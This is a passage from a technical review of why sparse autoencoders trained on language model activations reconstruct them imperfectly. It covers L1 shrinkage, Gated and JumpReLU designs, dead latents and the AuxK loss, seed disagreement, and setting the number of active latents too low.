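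With 64 active latents, writing the reconstructions back into the model lowered its next-token cross-entropy loss by 0.20, while reconstructions from an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. But the ordinary SAE did much better on the usual measure, normalised reconstruction error (0.13 against 0.24), and its reconstructions changed the model's output distribution far less.

Choosing the layer with the help of the correct next token could leak the answer, but the loss still fell by 0.21 when Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the model's own most likely next token instead. They also trained separate TopK SAEs at all 16 layers. Each of these raised the loss, as did a combination that applied their selection rule to them.

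They attribute this to the direction of the residual. The average absolute cosine between the residual and the gradient was 0.010, less than the 0.018 expected of random vectors, and the reconstruction was more closely aligned with the gradient than the original activation was. Adding back the component of the residual along the gradient lowered the loss by a further 0.11, while adding back the perpendicular component raised it by 0.33. They conclude that the SAE improves predictions by discarding parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the next token.

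The perpendicular component does affect the prediction, however. To first order, a step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged, but in this measurement it had three times the effect of the step along the gradient. The gradient therefore describes the model's response poorly at the size of real SAE errors.

The reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top guess was right and raised it by 0.14 on the others. Zeng and colleagues describe this as sharpening predictions that the model already supports. The discarded part of the activation seems to include whatever kept the model from assigning more probability to its top guess, which is useful when that guess is wrong. When they retrained the decoder to also match the model's original output distribution, the improvement disappeared and the loss was 0.07 above the original.

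The same effect appeared in three other models, with reductions from 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.15 in Qwen2.5 0.5B. The result is hard to apply to the error of an ordinary SAE, because one dictionary had to reconstruct activations from nine layers and none of the single-layer SAEs behaved this way. But it does show that a lower loss does not prove a reconstruction is more faithful, which matters for any attempt to identify a cause of the error by removing that cause and measuring the loss.

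## Coefficients that come out too small

Shrinkage is the easiest of the five causes to isolate because it comes from the L1 penalty, a single term in the training loss that researchers can change or remove.

### One latent under an L1 penalty

Take a single latent whose direction $y$ has length one, and let the activation be $a\,y$ with $a > 0$. If the latent takes the value $z \ge 0$, the loss is

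$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z .$$

Its derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, and setting this to zero gives

$$z = \begin{cases} a - \lambda/2 & \text{if } a > \lambda/2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function, which statisticians call the soft threshold, subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the strength of every feature, so a weak feature loses a larger share of its value and one weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. The shrinkage doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs, because inputs without it add nothing to the training loss.

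With several orthogonal features, the loss is a sum of such terms and the formula applies to each feature separately. Suppose 50 orthogonal features are active at strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$. Each latent then takes the value 0.9, the squared error is $50 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$, and the squared length of the activation is 50, so shrinkage alone gives an FVU of 1 percent. (This is an uncentred FVU, which divides by the mean squared length of the activation instead of its variance.) For features of equal strength $a$, the FVU is $(\lambda/2a)^2$, however many are active. Because the shrinkage is squared, moderate shrinkage produces only a small FVU. The latents would have to be 32 percent too small to produce an FVU of 10 percent.

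The penalty does far more damage when the activation consists of many weak components. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an orthogonal dictionary that contains every direction it needs. Their activation has one stable component and a Gaussian one, whose total squared size $b^2$ is spread over $k-1$ further directions. Let $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, the ratio of the soft threshold to the typical size of one of these coordinates. They prove that the code recovers at most

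$$b^2 \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

of the Gaussian component's squared length. At $u = 2$ this bound is about 5 percent of $b^2$, and working out the expected error directly shows that 92 percent of the component's variance stays in the residual. Most of that loss comes from coordinates that the threshold removes entirely. Replacing the L1 penalty would not necessarily help, since Ma and colleagues have a similar theorem for TopK.

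None of this requires any overlap between features, so the resulting error isn't interference error.

### Measuring shrinkage in a trained SAE

In a real SAE the directions do overlap and nobody knows the true coefficients, but a similar condition still holds. Training can scale any latent $z_i$ up or down while its decoder direction $\hat y_i$ keeps a length of one. At a minimum of the loss no such change helps, which requires

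$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(\hat y_i \cdot e)\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_i] .$$

The residual $e$ therefore still has an average component of $\lambda/2$ along each active latent's direction, with inputs weighted by the latent's value. Without the penalty, this average is zero.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias. Writing $\hat x$ for $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$, it is

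$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat x \cdot x]} .$$

If every reconstruction is multiplied by the same factor, squared error is smallest when that factor is $1/\gamma$. An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage lowers $\gamma$. In the example with 50 features, $\gamma$ is 0.9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 in ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as they raised $\lambda$.

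Rescaling by a common factor would remove an error of $(1/\gamma - 1)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x\rVert^2$, which is about 1 percent of the reconstruction's squared length at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 6 percent at $\gamma = 0.8$. Correcting each latent separately can recover more, because the soft threshold shrinks weak features by a larger proportion.

### Rescaling latents after training

In a 2024 study that Gao and colleagues discuss, Wright and Sharkey trained L1 SAEs with 2,048 latents on Pythia 70M, a small open language model, and found that the reconstructions were 11 to 16 percent too short in five of its six layers. They then tried the most direct remedy, giving each latent its own scaling factor and training these factors without the L1 penalty. They kept the encoder frozen, so the same latents fired as before.

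Rescaling reduced the squared error by 6 percent. The reconstructions had increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and rescaling reversed 16 percent of that increase. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9 and 24 percent. When Wright and Sharkey also trained the encoder, the code became much less sparse.

The learned factors only partly followed the soft-threshold formula. Stronger features needed less rescaling, as the formula predicts, but more frequent features needed more, even though frequency shouldn't have mattered. Even with the decoder retrained, the reconstructions in those five layers remained 2 to 8 percent too short, so the penalty's direct effect on the coefficients wasn't the only cause.

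### Keeping the penalty away from the coefficients

Rajamanoharan and colleagues start from the observation that the encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active, which requires some pressure towards sparsity, and it estimates their values, where the same pressure only introduces bias. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

$$h(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big) .$$

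The first factor is a gate that is either 0 or 1, and the second sets the latent's value when the gate is 1. The gate is a step function, and the L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of its input. Because a step function passes back no useful gradient, an extra loss term trains the gate by using the positive part of its input to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two factors are computed with the same weights, except for one scale per latent and the biases.

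In models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ close to 1 and needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable fidelity. To find out how much of this gain came from fixing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary L1 SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage in the one-layer model they tested, but accounted for only a small part of the improvement. They infer that the Gated SAE also learns better directions. Their results also got worse when they let the gate's loss term update the decoder and kept the architecture otherwise the same, which supports this inference. An L1 penalty thus seems to do more harm by worsening the dictionary and the choice of latents than by shrinking the coefficients.

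With shared weights, the gated encoder is equivalent to a single linear map followed by a JumpReLU. The penalty in JumpReLU SAEs doesn't shrink coefficients either, because it only counts active latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* explains how training can adjust the thresholds. The expected number of active latents is the sum of each latent's probability of having an input above its threshold $\theta_i$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ lowers that probability in proportion to how often the input lies close to $\theta_i$, and a smooth kernel around the threshold can estimate this frequency from a batch of data.

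A JumpReLU also handles crosstalk better than a ReLU. In the earlier worked example with 16,384 features, the encoder could suppress most false activations by ignoring readings below 2.25. A ReLU can only do this by subtracting 2.25 from every reading, which halves a true coefficient of 4.5. Doubling the output restores the coefficient's average but also doubles the remaining crosstalk. A JumpReLU sets readings below 2.25 to zero and passes the rest through unchanged.

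### Refitting the coefficients

Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK, which has no penalty, prevents shrinkage. They ran the encoder to find which latents were active, then kept the decoder and this active set fixed while they searched for the nonnegative latent values that minimised the squared error.

Refitting raised the latents' values on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. In both, it noticeably reduced the reconstruction error and the resulting damage to the model's next-token predictions. However, refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. Because it corrects all coefficient errors, not just shrinkage, shrinkage can account for at most that part of the gap. The rest must come from the active sets and the dictionaries, which agrees with the frozen-direction test on Gated SAEs.

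The improvement in TopK SAEs shows that their coefficients had errors, even though the coefficients were not too small on average. Crosstalk would produce such errors, and so would features that overlap with the active ones but have no latent of their own.

Refitting did better in a small replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), which trained both kinds of SAE on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. With about four latents active, refitting raised the L1 SAE's values by 22.5 percent and recovered 91.2 percent of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK SAE's values fell by only 0.05 percent. The direction of the effect matches Gao and colleagues' result, but its size probably doesn't carry over to language models. Four active latents can span half the dimensions of an eight-dimensional space, so adjusting their values can correct errors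 that would remain in a space of several hundred dimensions.

Gao and colleagues also compared the designs directly at 32,768 latents. For the same L0, TopK and Gated SAEs reached similar errors, and both had lower errors than ReLU SAEs and an earlier design called ProLU. ProLU uses the same activation function as JumpReLU, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that it did not address the problems of the L1 penalty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about JumpReLU SAEs trained to limit L0.

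### Shrinkage in current SAEs

These results date from 2024, and L1 shrinkage has since become mostly a historical problem because SAE designs have changed. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the Qwen3 SAEs don't penalize the size of a latent's value. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still warns that L1 penalties distort reconstructions and harm the model's predictions, but it also notes that Gated SAEs have become a common baseline.

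Some recent designs keep a milder form of the penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests its method together with p-annealing, which replaces $\lambda z$ with $\lambda z^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training. As $p$ falls, the penalty on a large latent depends less on its exact value. With $p = 1/2$, the 50 features in the earlier example would lose 5 percent of their strength instead of 10. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent its own penalty weight, which is smaller for latents with larger average values but never falls below a floor such as 0.1. Some shrinkage always remains, but at that floor the FVU in the example would drop from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a size penalty to TopK for a different reason, to make SAEs from different training runs agree better.

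Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope's SAEs have norms about 10 percent smaller than the activations, even though these SAEs were trained without an L1 penalty. If every coefficient were 10 percent too small and nothing else were wrong, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would be only 1 percent.

### Short reconstructions without a penalty

Omission is enough to explain a norm that is 10 percent too small. Suppose the SAE reconstructs one part of the activation perfectly and misses another part at right angles to it. Then

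$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert\hat x\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert} = \sqrt{1 - \mathrm{FVU}} .$$

An uncentred FVU of 0.19 makes the norm ratio 0.9, even though every active latent has the right value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an unbiased SAE with any error must produce reconstructions with a smaller mean squared norm than its inputs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes $\gamma$ as a measure of how far the SAE underestimates the norm, which isn't quite right, because omission reduces the norm but leaves $\gamma$ at 1.

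Engels and colleagues did not report $\gamma$, but the norm and the uncentred FVU determine it. With a norm ratio of 0.9, an identity given by Rajamanoharan and colleagues becomes

$$\gamma \approx \frac{1.62}{1.81 - \mathrm{FVU}} .$$

At an FVU of 0.10, $\gamma$ would be about 0.95, and rescaling the whole reconstruction would lower the FVU by only a quarter of a percentage point. At an FVU of 0.19 there is no bias to correct, and above that $\gamma$ exceeds 1, so the reconstructions are, if anything, too long for their accuracy.

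Engels and colleagues asked more narrowly whether the linear part of the SAE error was just the length lost to shrinkage. The cosine between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, which rules out shrinkage by a common factor as the main component of the linear error. Soft-threshold shrinkage is somewhat harder to exclude because it subtracts the same amount from strong and weak features, so the lost vector isn't exactly parallel to the activation. For orthogonal features with exponentially distributed strengths, the cosine between the two would be about 0.7 when the penalty is small.

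A cosine of 0.5 also means that about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along the activation. Either shrinkage or missing features could produce that component. If the error is orthogonal to the reconstruction and a linear map predicts a share $R^2$ of it, the cosine between the predicted error and the activation is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}/R^2}$, which is 0.52 for an FVU of 0.19 and an $R^2$ of 70 percent. Even a cosine of 1 would not have established shrinkage, because missing features alone would produce an error parallel to the activation in the evenly spread case described earlier.

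### Shrinkage as a response to noise

Coefficients can also be too small because small values are the best estimate available. Suppose the encoder reads a coefficient $w$ as $w + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the encoder may only multiply the reading by a constant $c$, the squared error in the coefficient is smallest at

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2] + \sigma^2} ,$$

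which is the signal variance divided by the signal variance plus the noise variance when $w$ has mean zero. Since $c$ is below 1, training on squared error alone produces shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey discuss this effect under its statistical name, regression dilution, and suggest that interference between features supplies the noise.

In the earlier example with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the coefficients were 4.5 and the crosstalk had a typical size of 0.93, which gives $c = 0.96$. But an SAE minimises the error in the activation, which requires about twice as much shrinkage, because the reconstruction includes part of the contributions of overlapping active features twice. If the encoder uses plain dot products and selects the right latents, the best common factor is 0.92. Applying it lowers the FVU from 4.5 to 3.8 percent. The coefficients are then 8 percent too small on average,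 while the reconstruction is only 2 percent too short.

In this example, $\gamma$ equals 1, since the common factor already minimises the squared error. A $\gamma$ clearly below 1 points to a penalty on the latents' size or to incomplete training, because an SAE trained on squared error alone could improve by scaling its latents up. A $\gamma$ of 1 doesn't guarantee that the coefficients are right. Refitting doesn't distinguish shrinkage caused by the penalty from shrinkage caused by crosstalk either, because with the true dictionary and the right active set it would restore the coefficients in both cases.

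When Gao and colleagues refit the coefficients in TopK SAEs, they saw no average increase. Either crosstalk shrank the coefficients only slightly, or something offset the shrinkage. The selection step may have offset it, since TopK keeps the latents with the highest readings, and these are more likely to be ones that crosstalk has pushed up.

When crosstalk is the only noise in the encoder's readings, making the feature directions orthogonal would remove this kind of shrinkage, so the error that comes with it counts as interference error. Other noise, such as a dense component of the activation, would shrink the coefficients in the same way, but it would persist in a larger space where the feature directions are orthogonal. Coefficients that are too small are therefore compatible with interference, but they are evidence for it only if the noise can be traced to other active features.

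## Missing features, dead latents and training that goes wrong

An SAE cannot reconstruct a feature that has no latent, even if its active latents all take the right values. The simplest reason for a missing feature is that the dictionary is too narrow. A wide dictionary can also miss features if many of its latents never fire, if training stops at a poor solution, or if the lowest-loss solution leaves features out.

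### Rare features and the width of the dictionary

A latent reduces the training loss more if its feature occurs more often. Suppose a feature has strength $a$, occurs with frequency $p$ and is orthogonal to the others. Giving it a latent lowers the average loss by $p\,a^2$ without a penalty, and by $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$ with an L1 penalty, according to the soft-threshold formula. If features are about equally strong, the autoencoder should therefore learn them roughly in order of frequency.

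Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i = C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the SAE learns the first $N$. The squared error from the rest is about

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i\,a^2 \;\approx\; C a^2 \int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di \;=\; \frac{C a^2}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha} .$$

Frequencies that fall as $i^{-1.22}$ would produce the $n^{-0.22}$ decline that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 at $k = 128$.

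When $\alpha$ is close to zero, this error shrinks so slowly that it is hard to tell from a constant in a scaling fit. In a model with a billion equally strong features, the $i$-th of which occurs on one token in $i$ (Zipf's law), an average token has about 21 active features. An SAE that has learned the 10 million most common features misses about 4.6 of those 21, or about 22 percent of the activation's squared length if we ignore overlap between features. Doubling the dictionary would recover only 3 percentage points.

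Wider dictionaries also need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, $n$, as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary a thousand times wider would need about 90 times as much text, or an eleventh as much per latent. They point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would approach zero.

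### How many features may be missing

Much of the evidence that SAEs learn features in order of frequency comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained L1 SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token.

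They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which ones had a latent of their own. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. The largest SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

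In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Chris Olah estimates how many features are missing. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah presumes each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model would have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. He calls the missing features "dark matter" and suspects they may be the vast majority. Features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find, he writes, without much more efficient methods.

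Engels and colleagues use the same phrase for missing variance, which is a different quantity. In the Zipf example, the SAE misses 99 percent of the features but only 22 percent of the squared length. If frequencies fell as $i^{-1.22}$ instead, the same 10 million latents would miss less than 3 percent of the squared length, however many rarer features there were. Olah's argument is about how many features are missing, so it doesn't establish how much of the error they cause. That depends on how quickly frequency and strength fall along the tail, which nobody has measured.

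An SAE can partly reconstruct a feature that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. Only the part of the feature's vector that the active latents cannot supply is left in the residual.

### Dead latents

A latent is usually considered dead if it hasn't fired over some large number of tokens, typically 10 million. Latents die because a latent with value zero doesn't affect the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient from that input. If an update makes a latent zero on every input, the reconstruction loss can't revive it. The risk grows with width, at least in a TopK SAE, because there are more latents but still only $k$ can be active on each input.

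About 2 percent of latents were dead in the smallest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 percent dead in a 2-million-latent SAE for GPT-2 small when they did nothing to prevent it.

One countermeasure is resampling, which reinitialises dead latents at intervals, usually so that they point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Another, ghost gradients, keeps the weights but computes a gradient for dead latents as if they had been active. Gao and colleagues use a related auxiliary loss called AuxK:

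1. During training, flag every latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the residual $e = x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$ as usual.
3. Among the flagged latents only, keep the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest encoder outputs. For GPT-2 small, $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 512.
4. Decode these latents into a vector $\hat e$, an attempt to reconstruct the residual.
5. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2$ to the main loss.

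The added term moves dead latents towards directions that the working latents miss. A latent takes part in the main reconstruction again once its encoder output is among the $k$ largest on some token. The extra step adds only about 10 percent more computation, because the encoder outputs are already available. However, the auxiliary reconstruction uses 512 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, while the main one in the GPT-2 test used 32, so the added term does very little to make a dead latent learn a sparse feature.

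Gao and colleagues also found that initialising each encoder row parallel to its decoder column reduced the number of dead latents and substantially lowered reconstruction error. With this initialisation and AuxK, only 7 percent of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. Auxiliary losses are now routine, and two of the more recent studies discussed below, on wrong L0 values and on attribution graphs, trained their SAEs with one.

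The 10-million-token rule can also count a working latent as dead if its feature is rare enough. Gao and colleagues note that one in 10 million is in some sense the minimum frequency for their latents, because AuxK applies to any latent that fires less often, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some survive. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train their largest SAE, and AuxK would apply to its latent for most of that training. AuxK, which is meant to remedy dead latents, may therefore limit how rare a learned feature can be.

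### How much error dead latents explain

Gao and colleagues report that large numbers of dead latents substantially increased reconstruction error. We can roughly estimate the increase from their scaling law for GPT-4 if we treat an SAE with dead latents as a narrower SAE with none.

| Width | $k$ | Dead latents | FVU with none dead | FVU with dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 32 | 90% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
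| 16 million | 128 | 65% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 16 million | 128 | 7% | 0.231 | 0.232 |

These are estimates from a fitted curve. The dead share in the first row comes from GPT-2 small, and the one in the second row comes from an L1 SAE for Claude. Still, the estimates suggest that dead latents account for very little of the error in an SAE with AuxK, and that even a dictionary with 90% of its latents dead loses only about 6 points. The loss is small for the same reason that widening a dictionary helps so little.

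Dead latents also distort scaling curves. The Claude SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working latents, so the number of working latents grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the nominal width. If the error fell as the number of working latents to the power $-0.22$, it would fall as the nominal width to the power $-0.15$. The curve would be flatter but still a power law. Dead latents would create an apparent floor only if the number of working latents stopped growing.

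### Runs that disagree

Two SAEs of the same width can learn different dictionaries from the same data, so training doesn't always find the $N$ most common features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using identical data in the same order and changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two runs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder rows and its decoder columns both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

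Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with nine different seeds, and about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in none of the other runs. The rarest latents tended to be the unshared ones, although some unshared latents fired often. Runs agreed less when the width or $k$ was larger, and more when training was longer. They also agreed more for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the loss.

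The different solutions that training finds can have almost the same reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two layers of Pythia 70M in eight runs that differed in initialisation or data order. The FVU ranged from 0.1090 to 0.1094 at the earlier layer and from 0.155 to 0.156 at the later one. All eight runs could still have stopped equally far above the lowest possible error, and comparing them would not reveal this.

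Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explain how different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent has a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in another run. The average was about 0.75. Their criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which also compares encoders, and their dictionaries were half as wide.

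Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The latents that rarely reappeared, the unstable ones, fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and contributed little to the reconstruction. Removing them reduced the explained variance much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. Together, the unstable latents occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did. This region was much the same in every run, so each run seems to cover it with a different set of directions.

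They also pooled latents from several runs, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly tuned the resulting SAE. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. If each run had missed important features by bad luck, we might expect the pooled dictionary to do clearly better. However, the latents were selected for stability rather than reconstruction, and in a related experiment further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that unstable directions help reduce the error.

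### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

An SAE may also need more training after its loss has stopped falling. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. This agreement, the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart in the other run, approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. In Pythia 410M, dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value with enough training.

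*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, from the same conference, reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction can appear to have converged under limited computation while the similarity of the decoders is still within 1.5 percent of the random value. Longer training raises this similarity, but agreement in the latents' firing and effects lags behind.

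Short training therefore probably causes some of the disagreement between seeds. It explains little of the reconstruction error, though, because the loss barely moves while the dictionary changes a great deal.

Agreement between seeds can be misleading. Liu found that when dead latents were resampled, agreement spiked to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of runs without resampling. The spike probably occurred because resampling points the latents of both runs towards the same badly reconstructed inputs.

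### What an optimal dictionary leaves out

Features could also lack latents even if training works perfectly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. He assumes that the latents can take whatever nonnegative values are best for each input, so the conditions don't reflect the limits of a one-pass encoder.

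One condition relates latents to each other. Take a dictionary with two latents, each of which is sometimes off, whose directions have cosine similarity $\cos\theta$. At an optimum, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that

$$\frac{z_2 - \mathbb{E}[z_2]}{\mathbb{E}[z_2]}$$

takes on inputs where $z_1 = 0$. For two independent sparse latents, the range includes everything from $-1$ to $1$, so any angle is possible. But if latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does, the expression is always $-1$ on these inputs. Then $\cos\theta$ would have to be 1, and the two latents would have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a latent that turns on only while another is active.

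Dorrell uses this to explain why a latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) splits in wider SAEs into separate latents for base64 letters, base64 digits and so on. Keeping a general latent alongside a more specific one would not be optimal. The general feature loses its own latent, but its direction remains part of each specific latent, so the loss need not add to the reconstruction error.

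Feature splitting uses up capacity. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also contained earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. New latents go partly to new features and partly to finer divisions of old ones. Features with curved sets of values could take up many more. Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, each ray of the data gets its own latent. The $N^{-\alpha}$ law assumes that every latent goes to a new feature, so the real error may fall more slowly than the law predicts.

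Dorrell also derives conditions on the residual. A simple version follows from the scaling argument in the discussion of shrinkage. At an optimum, neither turning a latent's decoder direction nor changing the decoder bias can reduce the error, which together with the earlier condition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z_i\,e] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\hat y_i .$$

A latent's value is uncorrelated with the residual, apart from shrinkage along the latent's own direction. A missing feature can stay entirely in the residual if it is uncorrelated with the learned latents. If it tends to occur with one of them, that latent's direction shifts towards the missing feature until the latent's value is no longer correlated with the residual.

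Without an L1 penalty, the residual is therefore uncorrelated with the reconstruction, whatever the error consists of. This extends the earlier result that $R^2$ equals the FVU when missing features are evenly spread. If the residual and the activation have the same principal directions, this equality holds along each direction separately, for any kind of error. An overall $R^2$ far above the FVU then means that the error is concentrated in directions that the SAE hardly reconstructs. Either missing features with their own directions or a dense component would produce this pattern.

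The argument holds only on data like the training data. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy his conditions on their training dataset but increasingly fail them on datasets that differ more from it.

### Too few active latents

A sparsity limit can exclude features even when the dictionary has room for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents (L0) over a batch of inputs. The SAE learned the true features exactly with an L0 of 11, but with an L0 of 5 every latent mixed several features.

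At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE, which had learned mixtures of the true directions, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. Training on reconstruction error therefore leads away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low. Comparing SAEs by their error at equal sparsity would also reject the correct one.

A small calculation shows why mixing helps. Let features 0 and 1 be orthogonal and of strength one. Suppose that the latent for feature 1 is active and that the limit leaves no place for feature 0, which is present on a share $q$ of these inputs. If the latent adds $y_1 + t\,y_0$ to the reconstruction, the average squared error is

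$$q\,(1-t)^2 + (1-q)\,t^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $t = q$. For $q = 0.6$, mixing lowers the error from 0.6 to 0.24. If the decoder bias already supplies $y_0$ in its average amount $p$, the best value is $t = q - p$, which is negative when feature 0 is less common than usual on these inputs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the true solution and lowered its L0 from 2 to 1.8. The latents for features positively correlated with feature 0 gained a positive component of feature 0. When they made the correlations negative, the component became negative too. Setting L0 too high also produced latents that mixed features, but many latents stayed correct.

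To find the right L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose taking the dot product of every decoder direction with a batch of activations, sorting the results from highest to lowest, and picking a value far enough down the list that it should belong to an inactive latent. This value rises when latents are mixtures of features, because they then overlap with many inputs that don't contain their main feature. In the toy model, it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at the L0 where small sets of latents worked best for classifying text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

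All the features in these toy models are orthogonal, so none of the error is interference error. If the conclusion about common SAEs is right, part of their residual comes from features that have latents, but whose latents are left out of the limited number that can be active. Widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 would reduce this part only a little, so much of it would probably end up in the constant term of a scaling fit. In the GPT-4 fit, that term does fall slightly as $k$ rises.

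## Errors the encoder makes when the dictionary is right

Suppose an SAE has a latent for every feature on an input, with exactly the right direction, and a sparsity limit loose enough to activate them all. It can still leave an error, because its encoder has to find the right latents and their values in a single pass. With the dictionary $D$ fixed, and leaving out the decoder bias, the best code for an activation $x$ is the solution of an optimisation problem:

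$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z \ge 0,\ \lVert z\rVert_0 \le k .$$

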